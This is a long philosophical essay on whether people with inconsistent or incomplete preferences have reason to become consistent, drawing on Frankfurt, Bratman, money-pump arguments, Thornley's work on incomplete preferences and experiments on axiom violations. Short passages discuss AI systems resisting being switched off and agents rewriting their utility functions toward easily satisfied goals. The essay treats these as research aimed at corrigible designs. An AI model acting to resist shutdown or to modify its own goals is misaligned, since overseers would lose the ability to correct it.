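In 2006 Richard Arneson imagined a pill that would remove his attachments to his spouse, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking, and give him new desires that would leave him better satisfied over his whole life. John Rawls had earlier called people "bare persons" if they would give up any attachment for greater overall satisfaction, and he objected to theories that treat us this way.

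Someone asked to give up one of two cherished wants for the sake of consistency could make a similar objection. Judged by what they care about now, they would lose something valuable and gain only consistency. They should therefore refuse, even if they would be glad of the change afterwards, unless they care more about consistency than about what they would lose.

But a person's present values can also favour becoming consistent. Francene, who pays to swap holiday tickets in a circle, presumably already cares about her money, so by her own standard she gains from settling on an order of preference. A person torn between two careers for ten years may have made little progress in either, and may mind this very much. People also accept that some large changes of outlook are good for those who undergo them. Bostrom and Ord (2006) point out in *The Reversal Test* that children grow into quite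 different people, and we don't think it is bad for them to grow up. So the argument for staying inconsistent is strongest when the person would lose something they deeply care about and gain only consistency. Even then, its strength depends on whether consistency is worth having for its own sake.

### Frankfurt on the divided will

Harry Frankfurt thought that a kind of unity he calls wholeheartedness is worth having for its own sake. His theory rests on meta-preferences, which he calls second-order desires. An unwilling addict, for example, wants the drug and also wants not to want it. Frankfurt calls him wholehearted despite his conflicting desires because he is entirely on one side of the conflict, whereas an ambivalent person is on both sides.

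Brunero's example of ambivalence is Sally, who would find a career in academic philosophy fulfilling. She could instead take a duller job in Silicon Valley and give far more to charities she cares about. She identifies with both aims.

Frankfurt calls ambivalence a "disease of the will" and says it is as irrational, in its way, as holding contradictory beliefs. He argues that ambivalence is self-defeating, because a divided will prevents people from pursuing their goals effectively, and that rational people avoid defeating themselves.

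Brunero answers that Sally could become a philosopher and remain ambivalent about it. Brunero grants, for the sake of argument, that she might be easier to distract than a single-minded colleague. But rationality doesn't require anyone to take the most effective means to their ends. A professor who wants more graduate students in class isn't irrational for choosing a less effective method than bribing them with good grades. Sally may likewise pursue philosophy less effectively because she also cares about charity. Rationality does require her to intend the steps she believes are necessary, such as applying to graduate school, but she can do that with mixed feelings.

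Frankfurt also makes the milder claim that being wholehearted is good in itself and that ambivalence is at best a necessary evil. Brunero says Frankfurt does not explain what is bad about ambivalence in a case like Sally's.

Even if Frankfurt were right, his ideal would only partly match that of choice theory. He says that an ambivalent person doesn't prefer either alternative and doesn't like them equally, which completeness forbids. But he objects to such gaps only among the desires a person identifies with. The unwilling addict can go on craving the drug, and may even take it, and still be wholehearted. The argument also doesn't concern gambles, so it doesn't support independence.

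### Bratman on plans and Korsgaard on action

Michael Bratman argues that we have a reason to govern our own lives, and that a person governs their life in some matter only if there is a clear answer to where they stand on it. Somebody who intends an end but doesn't intend the steps they know it requires has no clear stand on that end. They therefore have a reason to make their intentions coherent.

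Brunero thinks the argument yields too few reasons, because some people with incoherent intentions do have a clear stand. He thinks it also yields too many, because Sally, who is ambivalent, has no clear stand either. She would therefore have a weighty reason to stop being ambivalent, although there seems to be nothing wrong with her.

The second objection is less damaging if a person can take a stand without resolving the underlying conflict, and one of Bratman's examples suggests that they can. *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman, 2017) discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's young man, who must either stay with his mother or leave to fight with the Free French. He thinks the values on each side cannot be compared. If he decides to stay, he is acting on something he values, and Bratman counts him as governing himself. If he later changes his mind and leaves, he still governs himself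 at each moment, but less so over time, because he has broken the connection between his plans. He could avoid this by keeping to his first decision, and he could do so without judging that his mother matters more than France, so his ranking of the two can stay incomplete.

So Bratman supports consistent plans, which a person can have without consistent preferences. His view also helps the case of people who want to be responsible for their own changes. They argue that they value some of their traits partly because they brought them about themselves, and that they therefore have reason to refuse a consistency installed by an AI, which would not be their own doing. One could reply that nobody forms their wants alone, since parents, friends and books shape everyone. But if coherence is valuable as a part of governing oneself, it matters who brings it about.

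Asking an AI to make one's preferences consistent may not be enough for self-governance. Ulysses gets past the sirens by having himself tied to the mast, but Bratman classes this as self-management rather than self-governance, because the ropes prevent Ulysses from governing himself while the sirens sing. A person who arranges for an irresistible treatment to settle their conflicts is in a similar position during the treatment. They might govern themselves very well afterwards, so this is an objection to the method and not to being consistent.

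In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Christine Korsgaard makes the more ambitious claim that a person must be unified to act at all. In her view, a movement is someone's action only if it comes from the person as a whole, and not merely from some force at work in them. A person with conflicting impulses therefore needs a principle for deciding between them that they accept as their own. Since we have to act, she concludes, we have to unify ourselves.

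Korsgaard follows Plato in comparing a person to a city, which can act only if it has a constitution. The comparison suggests that a person needs only fairly modest unity to act. Citizens of a well-run city can disagree about nearly everything as long as they accept its way of reaching decisions. Likewise, a person could have a way of reaching decisions, and act on them, without completely ranking everything they care about. Korsgaard does hold that unity comes in degrees, and that bad actions unify a person less well than good ones. But if the reason to want more unity is that it makes us better at acting, someone who already acts well enough may reasonably ask what they would have to give up to get it.

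### Whether there is any reason to be coherent as such

These arguments are all attempts to derive the value of coherence from something else, such as success or self-governance. In *Why be rational?*, Kolodny (2005) argues that there are no reasons to comply with the requirements of rationality in general. We feel some pressure to be coherent, which he attributes to our beliefs about our reasons. For example, if I think I have decisive reason to see a doctor but don't intend to go, the pressure I feel comes from whatever I think counts in favour of going. Brunero reports that Kolodny has also called it "outlandish" to put "psychic tidiness" on a list with pleasure, friendship and knowledge.

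On Kolodny's view, a person who believes they have good reason to keep two conflicting wants is under no pressure to drop either. This is compatible with Carlsmith's suggestion that consistency might be one value to weigh among others, except that Kolodny would ask what consistency is good for.

People can also become coherent by making the wrong change to their attitudes. Kieran Setiya describes a smoker who cannot change his intention to smoke or his belief that smoking requires him to intend to buy a pack. He can become coherent only by intending to buy cigarettes, but it would be odd to conclude that he ought to. Bratman replies that such a man is probably under a compulsion, in which case he cannot govern himself in this matter and the usual reason for coherence does not apply. Either way, it is poor advice to tell someone to become consistent without knowing which of their attitudes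 would change.

Way (2022), in a review of Alex Worsnip's *Fitting Things Together*, describes a view more favourable to coherence. According to Worsnip, what makes a combination of attitudes incoherent is that anyone fully aware of holding them all would be disposed to revise at least one. For example, someone who believes both that Brazil will win the World Cup and that France will win it can hardly keep both beliefs once they notice.

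This definition separates the earlier cases fairly well. Francene would probably revise her preferences as soon as she saw that they were circular. But someone who wants both solitude and family life can consider the two wants together for years without being disposed to drop either. The same is true of Sally and her two careers. Such people are not incoherent in Worsnip's sense, and becoming more aware of their conflicting wants would not by itself resolve the conflict.

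Worsnip also argues that incoherence gives us a reason to leave some combinations of options out of our deliberation. A person deciding whether to attend a conference in Auckland considers flying there or staying at home, but not going without flying. Way suggests that a more natural explanation is that the person can't get there without flying. Whichever of them is right, the reason is about which combinations to consider, so a person can follow it without giving up any of their wants.

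### The charge of status quo bias

A sceptic may say that these are rationalisations, and that people want to stay inconsistent merely because they are inconsistent now. People often favour what they already have. Bostrom and Ord describe a survey in which California electricity customers chose among six combinations of reliability and price. Some customers had much more reliable service than others. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% preferred what they had and 5.7% preferred the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3% preferred what they had and 5.8% preferred the more reliable service at the higher price.

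To detect this bias, Bostrom and Ord propose the reversal test. If someone thinks that increasing some quantity would have bad consequences overall, we ask whether decreasing it would too. If they say yes, they are claiming that the present amount is better than anything slightly above or below it. Few amounts have this property, so the person should explain why the present one does. If they can't, we have reason to suspect bias. In Bostrom and Ord's example, many people who oppose raising intelligence would also oppose lowering it.

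Applying the test here means asking people who refuse to be made more consistent whether they would agree to be made less so. The answer probably depends on the kind of inconsistency. Hardly anyone would agree to have more circular preferences, but most people would presumably be happy to have fewer, so they show no attachment to the present amount that bias could explain. People do, however, take on new conflicting wants all the time. Someone who makes a close friend in another country, or discovers a second vocation, will be more torn than before and may be delighted. People accept more conflict when it comes with something worth caring about and resist less conflict when it would mean losing something they care about, which is a consistent attitude rather than a preference for the status quo.

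A person who turns down both changes can still try to give the explanation the test requires. Bostrom and Ord discuss four explanations people might offer when the test is about intelligence.

- **Evolution** may already have set the quantity at its best level. This is plausible for the size of the heart relative to the body, but much less so for the mind, since our surroundings have changed and evolution doesn't select for happiness. The commenter who said that evolution favours consequentialism would also have to explain why it stopped where it did.
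- **Transition costs** may outweigh the benefits. They are real for someone who would have to give up a career or a relationship, but people pay them once and may enjoy the benefits for life.
- **Risk** may justify caution, but only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains. Here the person has a special reason for caution, because a change that removes one of their wants may also remove their motive for reversing it.
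- **Personal identity** may be at stake, since a radical change could replace the person rather than benefit them. Growing up shows that a very large change need not do this.

Bostrom and Ord designed a second test to set aside transition costs and worries about identity. Suppose a poison in the water slightly damages everyone's brain, and people take a permanent treatment that exactly offsets the damage. Years later the poison disappears, so everyone will become cleverer than they were at the start. It would be absurd to put the poison back to prevent this.

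In a parallel case about consistency, an illness makes Sally more torn between philosophy and charity, a permanent treatment offsets the effect, and then the illness passes, leaving her more settled than she ever was. If she still cares about both and merely finds it easier to decide between them, it would be strange for her to want the illness back. If she has stopped caring about charity, she may not miss that concern, but we could understand why her earlier self would want to prevent the recovery. This suggests that she had reason to protect her concern for charity, not her indecision.

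The reversal test also has limits. Bostrom and Ord note that it is less conclusive about very large changes, and turning an ordinary person into a fully consistent agent would be a very large one. The test is also meant for judgements about which consequences are good. In one experiment they cite, about 90% of students randomly given a mug or a chocolate bar declined to swap it for the other. Bostrom and Ord allow that the students may simply have become attached to what they had, and that this need not be irrational. A wish to remain the person one is could be a similar attachment. Status quo bias probably explains some of people's reluctance to become more consistent, but the test cannot show that it explains all of it.

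### What each argument objects to

Only the wish to direct one's own changes is an objection to outside imposition as such. An AI could respect it by leaving people to resolve their inner conflicts themselves, and some would then choose to become more consistent. The Ulysses case adds an objection to the process. Consent alone doesn't answer it, because a person can agree in advance to something they will be unable to stop. The satisficer argument is also an objection to the process, specifically to any procedure that reduces many loose wants to one demanding goal, although it appears to be about the resulting life.

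The arguments from plural values and from present values do object to the resulting self, because it has lost something worth caring about. Neither argument counts against a self that keeps all its wants and has a settled way of choosing between them. Bratman and Korsgaard can show at most that we need this much unity.

Even if every want survives, there are still two reasons to refuse a complete ranking. One is the belief that some values cannot be compared, so any ranking would misrepresent them. The other is an ideal of character, such as the humility that *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* proposes, in which the self is multiple and precarious. The paper rejects wholeheartedness because it treats ambivalence and conflict as defects. Anyone who still held that belief or that ideal after full reflection would have the preference that the 2017 commenter attributed to everyone. The arguments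 show that a person could hold either without an obvious mistake, but they give no reason to expect that everyone would.

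## Formal results on whether inconsistent agents would choose consistency

A person who refuses a complete ranking because it would misrepresent their values might change their mind if being inconsistent kept making them lose things they want. Idealisation would presumably make them aware of such losses. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, found that none of the usually cited "coherence theorems" proves what AI safety researchers have often claimed they prove, that any agent who doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to do worse, by its own standards, than it could have done. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, identifies the preferences that a utility function can represent and doesn't address losses. The link between inconsistency and loss comes from money-pump arguments, which depend on disputable assumptions.

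### Circular preferences

Carlsmith's Francene, who prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, can lose money in the same way as the stamp collector. Suppose she has a ticket to New York and will pay 10 euros for each swap to a city she prefers. A dealer can sell her a swap to Los Angeles, then to San Francisco, then back to New York, which leaves her with her original ticket and 30 euros less.

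This version of the argument is weak, because Francene treats each offer as if it were the last. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends the axioms of expected utility but grants that someone who looks ahead can avoid being exploited this way. Suppose Francene knows that there will be three offers and that refusing one ends the trading. She can see that she would accept the third, so accepting the second would mean going to New York 30 euros poorer. She would rather go to Los Angeles 10 euros poorer, so she would refuse the second offer. She therefore accepts only the first, paying 10 euros for a trip she prefers to the one she had.

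Gustafsson avoids this with a different sequence of offers. The dealer first asks Francene for 10 euros to go away and leave her with New York. If she refuses, he will offer to swap New York for San Francisco, and if she refuses that too, for Los Angeles. Francene reasons backwards from the last offer, which she would accept because she prefers Los Angeles to New York. The second offer is therefore a choice between San Francisco and Los Angeles, and she would take San Francisco. So if she refuses to pay at the start, she will end up with San Francisco. She prefers New York to San Francisco by more than 10 euros, so she pays, although she could have kept New York for nothing by refusing all three offers. If small changes in her wealth never alter her preferences, a longer sequence can make her pay over a million dollars.

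Francene loses money even with foresight, but the argument needs several assumptions. She must know all the offers in advance, because losing to someone who knows more than you is no sign of irrationality. She must prefer each trip strongly enough to pay something for it. At each step she must compare only the options still open to her, whatever she planned earlier. If she could resolve to refuse every offer and stick to that, she would keep her money. Gustafsson replies that she would then have to turn down Los Angeles at the last offer while preferring it. She could instead change her preferences so that refusing came easily, but she would then be conceding that her old preferences were a problem.

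He also assumes that preferences are irrational if they would force someone to act irrationally in even one possible situation, however unlikely. He says he isn't trying to show that circular preferences tend to have bad effects. But if somebody offered to remove Francene's, she would want to know whether they do.

Levy, in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, treats the risk of exploitation as a symptom of another problem with circular preferences. Whichever trip Francene chooses, she prefers another, so her preferences cannot settle her choice, which is what preferences are for. This gives her a reason to break the circle even if no dealer is trying to take her money. The objection doesn't apply to someone who cannot rank two careers, because after choosing one they don't prefer the other.

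### Incomplete preferences

Mandler's *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local* (2025) says that preferences can be incomplete when people think several conflicting utility functions are reasonable ways to decide. Thornley gives a numerical model in the comments under Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), a forum post about whether agents would keep such preferences. In the model, a person judges careers by love and money, and thinks love deserves between 40% and 60% of the weight.

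| Career | Love | Money | Score if love has 40% | Score if love has 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountancy | 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Accountancy with a small raise | 0 | 11 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| Music | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

The raise makes accountancy better at every weight. But music is better than both versions of accountancy at one end of the range and worse than both at the other, so the person cannot rank it against either. This differs from indifference, because if the person were indifferent between accountancy and music, even a tiny raise would make them prefer accountancy.

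The same structure can lose people money. Let A be a walking holiday, A+ the same holiday plus 10 euros, and B a week in a city. A traveller prefers A+ to A but can't rank B against either. She has A+, and someone offers her B for it. She has no preference against the swap, so she makes it. Someone then offers her A for B, and she swaps again for the same reason. She ends up with A, 10 euros worse off than if she had kept A+.

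Her preferences, unlike Francene's, never compelled her to go along with this. Thornley proposes a rule that she never take an option worse than one she has already given up. She has given up A+, and A is worse than A+, so she refuses A and keeps B. The rule doesn't make her act against her preferences, since she doesn't prefer A to B.

Thornley proves that this holds generally for anyone whose strict preferences are transitive, who knows the offers in advance and who can reason backwards. Suppose the rule forced her to choose against a preference, taking Z when she preferred Y. This could happen only if Y were worse than some option X that she had turned down. Z is worse than Y, so by transitivity Z is also worse than X. Everything still open to her would then be worse than X, and she would have foreseen this and kept X.

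Gustafsson would reject the rule. In his view, once A+ is gone, the traveller should consider only what she can still get. Her mistake was to make the first swap, because it risked a loss and could bring her nothing she preferred to A+. He then constructs a sequence of offers that makes even a cautious person pay. The traveller has A, and a dealer will make up to four offers, going on to the next only if she refuses.

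1. She keeps A and pays him 10 euros to go away.
2. She keeps A and pays him 20 euros to go away.
3. She swaps A for B.
4. She swaps A for B and pays 10 euros.

At the fourth offer she might accept or refuse, so at the third she would take B to avoid the risk of paying 10 euros for it. She cannot rank paying the 20 euros against going on to B, so at the second offer she might do either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks a loss of 20 euros, and it cannot lead to anything she prefers to A with 10 euros less. So she pays the 10 euros, although she could have kept A for free.

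With Thornley's rule she can refuse safely. If she has declined to pay 10 euros for A, she will not later pay 20 for it, and if she has declined B, she will not later accept B with 10 euros less. So the dispute is about whether an option she no longer has may influence her choice. Such influence is hard to defend in Francene's case, because she would have to act against what she prefers at the time. Thornley points out that with a gap, the earlier option only breaks a tie. Bratman's young man does something similar when he keeps to his decision to stay with his mother without concluding that she matters more than France.

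Other work supports the view that gaps in preferences need not lead to losses. In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, Bradley (2015) argues that rationality doesn't require preferences to be complete, and so doesn't require them to be transitive either. It is enough that they satisfy Suzumura consistency, which rules out any cycle of "at least as good as" that contains a strict preference. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proves that when no chance is involved, agents who meet this condition can never be forced into a sure loss by their preferences, even if they don't look ahead. If they also plan by a rule much like Thornley's, they avoid the losses that their preferences allow but don't force, and this result extends to choices that involve chance. Agents who forget what they have turned down could still lose money, but they could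 keep better records instead of changing their preferences.

### Whether torn agents would bind themselves to a complete ranking

Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent that avoids losses would still miss gains, and would therefore want complete preferences. In their example, two friends share a pizza and either can veto a change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John likes anchovy least and David likes it most. John would veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David would veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. They can therefore never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both would be happier with pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell think of a torn individual as several parts that each have a veto.

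Their solution is for the friends to give up some of their vetoes in advance, at random, in the right proportions. In the holiday example, suppose that on 40 occasions the traveller has A and is offered B, and on 80 others she has B and is offered A+. If she refuses every swap that she doesn't positively prefer, she takes 40 A holidays and 80 B holidays. Suppose instead that she commits in advance to accepting all the swaps to B and a random half of the swaps to A+. She gains 40 B holidays and gives up 40 others for A+, so she still takes 80 B holidays, but the other 40 are A+ instead of A, which leaves her 400 euros better off.

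But she gains this only by acting as if she ranked B above A and, half the time, as if she ranked A+ above B. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with such gaps has an incentive to complete its ranking, and that only preferences a utility function can represent are stable. They present this as a sketch and acknowledge that it assumes, among other things, that an agent's parts agree about which offers are likely.

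Thornley replied that the gain comes from giving up the short-sighted rule of refusing everything one doesn't positively prefer, not from completing the preferences. A traveller who has A and knows that she can later swap B for A+ should swap A for B and then B for A+. Under Thornley's fuller rule, she discards any series of trades if another is at least as good by every utility function she finds reasonable and better by at least one, and she chooses freely among the rest. If she doesn't know that the second swap is coming, she may miss the gain, but then she also doesn't know of any reason to change her preferences.

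Wentworth answered that real agents are usually somewhere in between, because they plan ahead without knowing which offers they will get. Thornley responded by treating the uncertain prospect as an option in its own right. If there is an even chance that someone will offer A+ for B, taking B is a gamble. The traveller takes the gamble if she prefers it to A, and she makes no mistake by keeping A if she cannot rank the two. One commenter was unpersuaded, because a traveller who keeps A may later regret passing up the chance to get A+.

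Over a lifetime of small, similar choices, a policy fixed in advance may well bring gains that nobody would find by considering each offer separately. But the traveller could adopt such a policy and remain as torn as before about walking and cities. Wentworth and Petersen disagree about whether following a plan amounts to having complete preferences.

Petersen examined the worry that agents who follow a rule of this kind will gradually come to behave as if their preferences were complete. He proves that this doesn't happen if the options stay the same. If unexpected options appear, some gaps in their preferences may close in practice, but only up to a limit. If an agent can compare options within groups but not across them, the choice between the best options of the different groups always remains open.

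In the comments under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that the agent merely completes its preferences at the start. It picks a plan, then acts as if it had whatever complete preferences fit that plan. Petersen answered that picking an option is not the same as preferring it. A hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water has to walk towards one of them. Once it sets off for the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it may well go to the water next time.

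Wentworth was considering Thornley's proposal to use incomplete preferences to build AI systems that don't resist being switched off, and for that purpose only the system's behaviour matters. A person who doesn't want their conflicts removed may care instead about whether they have to accept a complete ranking of their options. They can book the walking holiday, go on it, and still think that the city would have been neither better nor worse, even though their behaviour fits a complete ranking.

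Two other comments under *Why Not Subagents?* bear on people in particular. One suggested that an agent's parts might dislike having their preferences completed, and so decline the deal. This is essentially the preference against being made consistent, which Wentworth and Lorell's argument leaves out because the friends in their example care only about pizza. The other pointed out that the argument needs trades one can repeat and reverse. People are often most torn about things like having children or emigrating, which they cannot swap back and forth, so a contract to make such swaps would gain them little.

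### The cost of staying inconsistent

Even if inconsistency costs a person money, they may reasonably choose to stay inconsistent. Suppose others exploit ten of someone's choices a year, and the person loses 5 euros each time. A treatment would make them consistent and save them these 50 euros, but they would pay up to 200 euros a year to keep their mind unaltered. By their own valuation, refusing the treatment leaves them 150 euros a year better off.

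Gustafsson's principle that it is irrational to pay for what one could keep for free doesn't apply here, because the person cannot keep both the 50 euros and their unaltered mind. How many people would put the figure as high as 200 euros is an empirical question, as is whether people accept the axioms once someone explains them.

With these figures, the person's own valuation begins to favour the treatment at 40 exploited choices a year, or at ten if each costs 20 euros. Someone whose inconsistency costs them 5,000 euros on a house loses in one day what they would pay to keep their mind unaltered for 25 years. Repeated small losses can also be enough. At 30 euros a round, Francene's losses pass 200 euros in the seventh round, and a dealer who knew her preferences and could make offers all day would reach that total quickly. An automated system might do this to many people at once.

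This assumes that the only alternatives are to accept the losses or become consistent about everything. There are usually easier defences. Someone with gaps in their preferences can follow Thornley's rule, which takes only some attention. Francene could wait a day before each swap, or ask a friend to check the dealer's offers. She could also settle on an order for her three cities without changing her other preferences, and she might not mind that at all. The treatment is worth having only if it is better than the best of these defences.

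The calculation should also include missed gains. A commenter under *Why Not Subagents?* held that every agent with limited powers has slightly imprecise preferences and would do better, by its own standards, with more precise ones, but that the money lost is usually small compared with the effort of working them out. If so, even people who don't value being torn between options would often have reason to leave their preferences imprecise.

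### A consistent ranking that favours the inconsistent self

It is not contradictory to prefer being inconsistent. One can show this by ranking pairs that each consist of a state of the world and a kind of self. For example, using the figures above, each pair's score could be its amount in euros, plus 200 if the self is torn.

| State of the world | Kind of self | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| No money lost | Torn | 200 |
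| 50 euros lost | Torn | 150 |
| No money lost | Consistent | 0 |
| 50 euros lost | Consistent | −50 |

Every pair has a number, so the ranking is complete and transitive. If the person ranks gambles over these pairs by expected utility, their preferences also satisfy independence. They would still rather be torn and lose 50 euros than be consistent and lose nothing.

However, nobody can rank everything and still be torn. A full ranking of this sort would have to belong to someone other than the torn person, such as Railton's idealised adviser, or to an AI system's model of what is good for them. The torn person can hold only part of it. They can, without contradiction, prefer being torn to being consistent when the money is the same, while having no view about walking and cities.

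A critic may object, with some basis, that including the kind of self in the outcome is cheating. If outcomes can be described in any detail, a utility function can fit any behaviour. For example, a function could assign one to every complete history in which Francene does what she would in fact do at each point, and zero to all others. She would then maximise utility by paying 30 euros to go round in a circle. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote the same kind of degenerate function for the fruit buyer. If such functions are allowed, everyone is already consistent, so the claim that agents must become consistent has content only if we restrict what utility may depend on.

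One restriction is to count only the final state, as Wentworth (2024) does in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*. Francene then fails the test, because she ends up with New York and 30 euros less when she could have had New York and kept her money. But the preference for being torn can pass, because the final state includes what kind of person someone is.

Gustafsson instead treats two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference. He thinks it is irrational to care whether one could have had the same thing for free, so Francene cannot defend herself by claiming that New York is a different outcome when she has missed a chance to keep it for free. But he does count some differences in the person. Someone might prefer staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. This looks circular, but someone who stays at home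 when they could have gone mountaineering is a coward, and it is plausibly rational to care about that. If one may care about being a coward, it is hard to see why one may not care about being single-minded. Anyone who thinks otherwise needs an argument about what is worth caring about, and none of these theorems provides one.

This makes it easy to invent excuses. Francene could claim that she enjoys swapping tickets and is happy to pay for it. But a real preference should affect her other choices. If she enjoys swapping, she should still want to do it once she understands that she will end up where she began. Likewise, someone who values being torn should be willing to give something up for it when the trade-off is clear.

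### Stability under self-modification

Another argument for consistency is based on what agents would do if they could rewrite their own preferences. An agent that maximises a utility function usually has a reason to keep it, since a future self with different goals would do less to achieve its present ones. If inconsistent agents have no similar reason to keep their preferences, repeated self-modification should eventually give them a utility function, which they would then keep. Idealisation is a kind of repeated self-modification, so one might expect it to end with a utility function too.

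In 2016, Tom Everitt and co-authors formally studied self-modification in agents that already maximise utility. They concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent anticipates the effects of changing itself and judges them by its current utility function. An agent that judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then has an incentive to adopt one that is easy to satisfy, so even an agent that maximises utility won't necessarily keep its utility function. Because these agents maximise utility from the start, the result gives no evidence that an inconsistent agent would choose to become like them. It suggests only that an agent that did so might not want to change back, which is a reason for someone with conflicting preferences to be careful about making the change.

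A utility function can also favour its own removal. A consistent agent that maximised the function in the table above would gain 200 by making itself torn, minus any later losses to exploiters. The usual argument for stability assumes that the agent cares about things other than what kind of agent it is.

In the comments under *Why Not Subagents?*, though, Thornley concedes that an agent has less reason to protect a gap than a preference. An agent that prefers one option to another has a reason to resist having that preference reversed, because its future self would make choices that it now regards as worse. An agent that cannot rank A and B has no such reason to resist acquiring a preference for A, because its future self would choose A, which it does not now regard as worse than B. Thornley mentions an argument by Tim L. Williamson that filling in a gap can lead to bad choices between other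 options, but was not convinced by the short version of it.

As a possible remedy, Thornley suggests training an AI system to treat keeping its current pattern of preferences as a goal in itself. In a person, that goal would amount to a preference against being made consistent. It would give a torn person a reason to refuse a complete ranking, and without it they may have no reason to turn down even a small reward for accepting one.

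## Experiments on whether people want to obey consistency rules

Someone can understand a money-pump argument and still not want to change their preferences. Economists have studied how people react when they learn that their choices break an axiom. In a typical experiment, people choose between gambles, learn that some of their choices break an axiom, and get a chance to choose again. This is a very small-scale form of extrapolation, except that people revise their choices themselves, whereas an AI extrapolating their preferences would have to predict the revisions.

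### Savage, Allais and the hundred tickets

The experiments grew out of a disagreement between the American statistician Leonard Savage and the French economist Maurice Allais. At a conference in Paris in 1952, Allais asked Savage to make some hypothetical choices. In the standard version of the problem, a ticket drawn from a hundred decides how many million francs a person wins.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
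|---|---|---|---|
| First problem, safe | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First problem, risky | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| Second problem, safe | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Second problem, risky | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Many people choose the safe option in the first problem and the risky one in the second. But within each problem, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option one chooses, and on the other eleven tickets the two problems are identical. Savage's sure-thing principle, a close relative of independence, therefore requires people to choose the safe option in both problems or the risky option in both. Savage himself violated the principle at first, but after thinking the problem through he reversed one of his choices and concluded that he had corrected an error. Allais did not consider the common pattern an error, because a prudent person may give up a lot for certainty and only the first problem offers a certain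 payoff.

Some behavioural economists claim they can identify the preferences underlying people's inconsistent choices. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) analysed the structure of Savage's reasoning and concluded that it doesn't support such claims. Savage may have formed a new preference by reasoning rather than discovered one he already had. The same doubt applies to any extrapolation of preferences that relies on reflection.

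In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon gave people decisions designed to make them break various axioms, discussed the violations with them, and let them change their answers. According to *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026), this early work suggested that people find transitivity compelling and want to correct violations of it. But the samples were small, the incentives were weak or absent, and the experimenters often guided the discussion.

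In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky had 29 subjects make hypothetical choices like those in the table. The subjects then read an argument against their choices, whether they had followed the principle or broken it, and chose again. Breaking the principle was still the most common pattern afterwards.

Humphrey and Kruse repeated this test in 2024 with 147 people and real money. At first, 60 people broke the sure-thing principle, and 32 of them obeyed it after reading an argument for doing so. The other 87 obeyed it at first, and 33 of them broke it after reading an argument for Allais's pattern, nearly all by following that pattern. The number of people breaking the principle therefore rose only from 60 to 61, although 65 people had switched.

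The arguments reduced some violations more than others. Some people had initially chosen the risky option in the first problem and the safe option in the second, a pattern nobody has defended, but only 11 people ended up with it. Of those who began with Allais's own pattern, 17 kept it and 16 switched to obeying the principle.

These results partly resemble Armstrong's hundred-year case, in which the person adopts the view of whichever philosopher they meet first. Unlike that person, more than half of Humphrey and Kruse's subjects kept their original position. But the others were influenced by the argument they read, so an extrapolation that included only Savage's argument would probably make people look more attached to consistency than one that also included Allais's.

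### Letting a rule choose

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, about six rules of interest before showing them particular gambles. Coloured circles stood for unspecified gambles, so subjects had to judge each rule in the abstract. Prizes ranged from 0 to 30 dollars.

- **Dominance:** if, for every sum of money, A is at least as likely as B to pay more than that sum, choose A.
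- **Transitivity:** if you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C.
- **Independence:** if you choose A over B, choose a mixture of A and C over the same mixture of B and C.
- **Branch independence:** if you choose a mixture of A and C over the same mixture of B and C, choose the same way when D replaces C in both.
- **Irrelevant alternatives:** if you choose A from A, B and C, choose A when only A and B are on offer.
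- **Repeat choice**, which Nielsen and Rehbeck call consistency: if you choose A over B once, do so every time.

Subjects decided, for each rule, whether to let it choose for them or choose for themselves. Their answer could affect their earnings, because a random draw at the end selected one decision from the whole experiment for payment. If the draw selected the transitivity rule, for example, the subject would choose between A and B and then between B and C. A subject who chose A and then B would automatically get A rather than C if they had adopted the rule, and would otherwise choose between A and C themselves. The instructions told subjects to decline a rule if they could think of situations where it wouldn't give them their favourite option.

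Each rule also had a control version that prescribed the opposite. Under the control for transitivity, for instance, someone who preferred A to B and B to C would get C rather than A. Six meaningless rules made the pairs of opposing rules harder to notice.

Subjects then made 33 choices between gambles, which Nielsen and Rehbeck selected because similar choices had led people to break the rules in earlier studies. Finally, subjects saw each conflict between a rule they had adopted and their choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave both unchanged. The table gives the results in percentages. The last three columns show how people dealt with each conflict, except for a few who did something else, such as changing their choices in a way that still broke the rule.

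| Rule | Adopted the rule | Adopted its opposite | Broke it at least once after adopting it | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 90 | 9 | 85 | 29 | 21 | 49 |
| Repeat choice | 85 | 5 | 46 | 79 | 0 | 13 |
| Transitivity | 83 | 11 | 43 | 66 | 5 | 17 |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83 | 12 | 38 | 78 | 2 | 19 |
| Independence | 83 | 14 | 75 | 34 | 16 | 47 |
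| Branch independence | 82 | 15 | 24 | 55 | 0 | 41 |

In the online appendix, Nielsen and Rehbeck report that 60% of subjects adopted all six rules. But adopting a rule didn't help people follow it. Those who adopted a rule broke it 30% of the time, and those who declined it broke it 24% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

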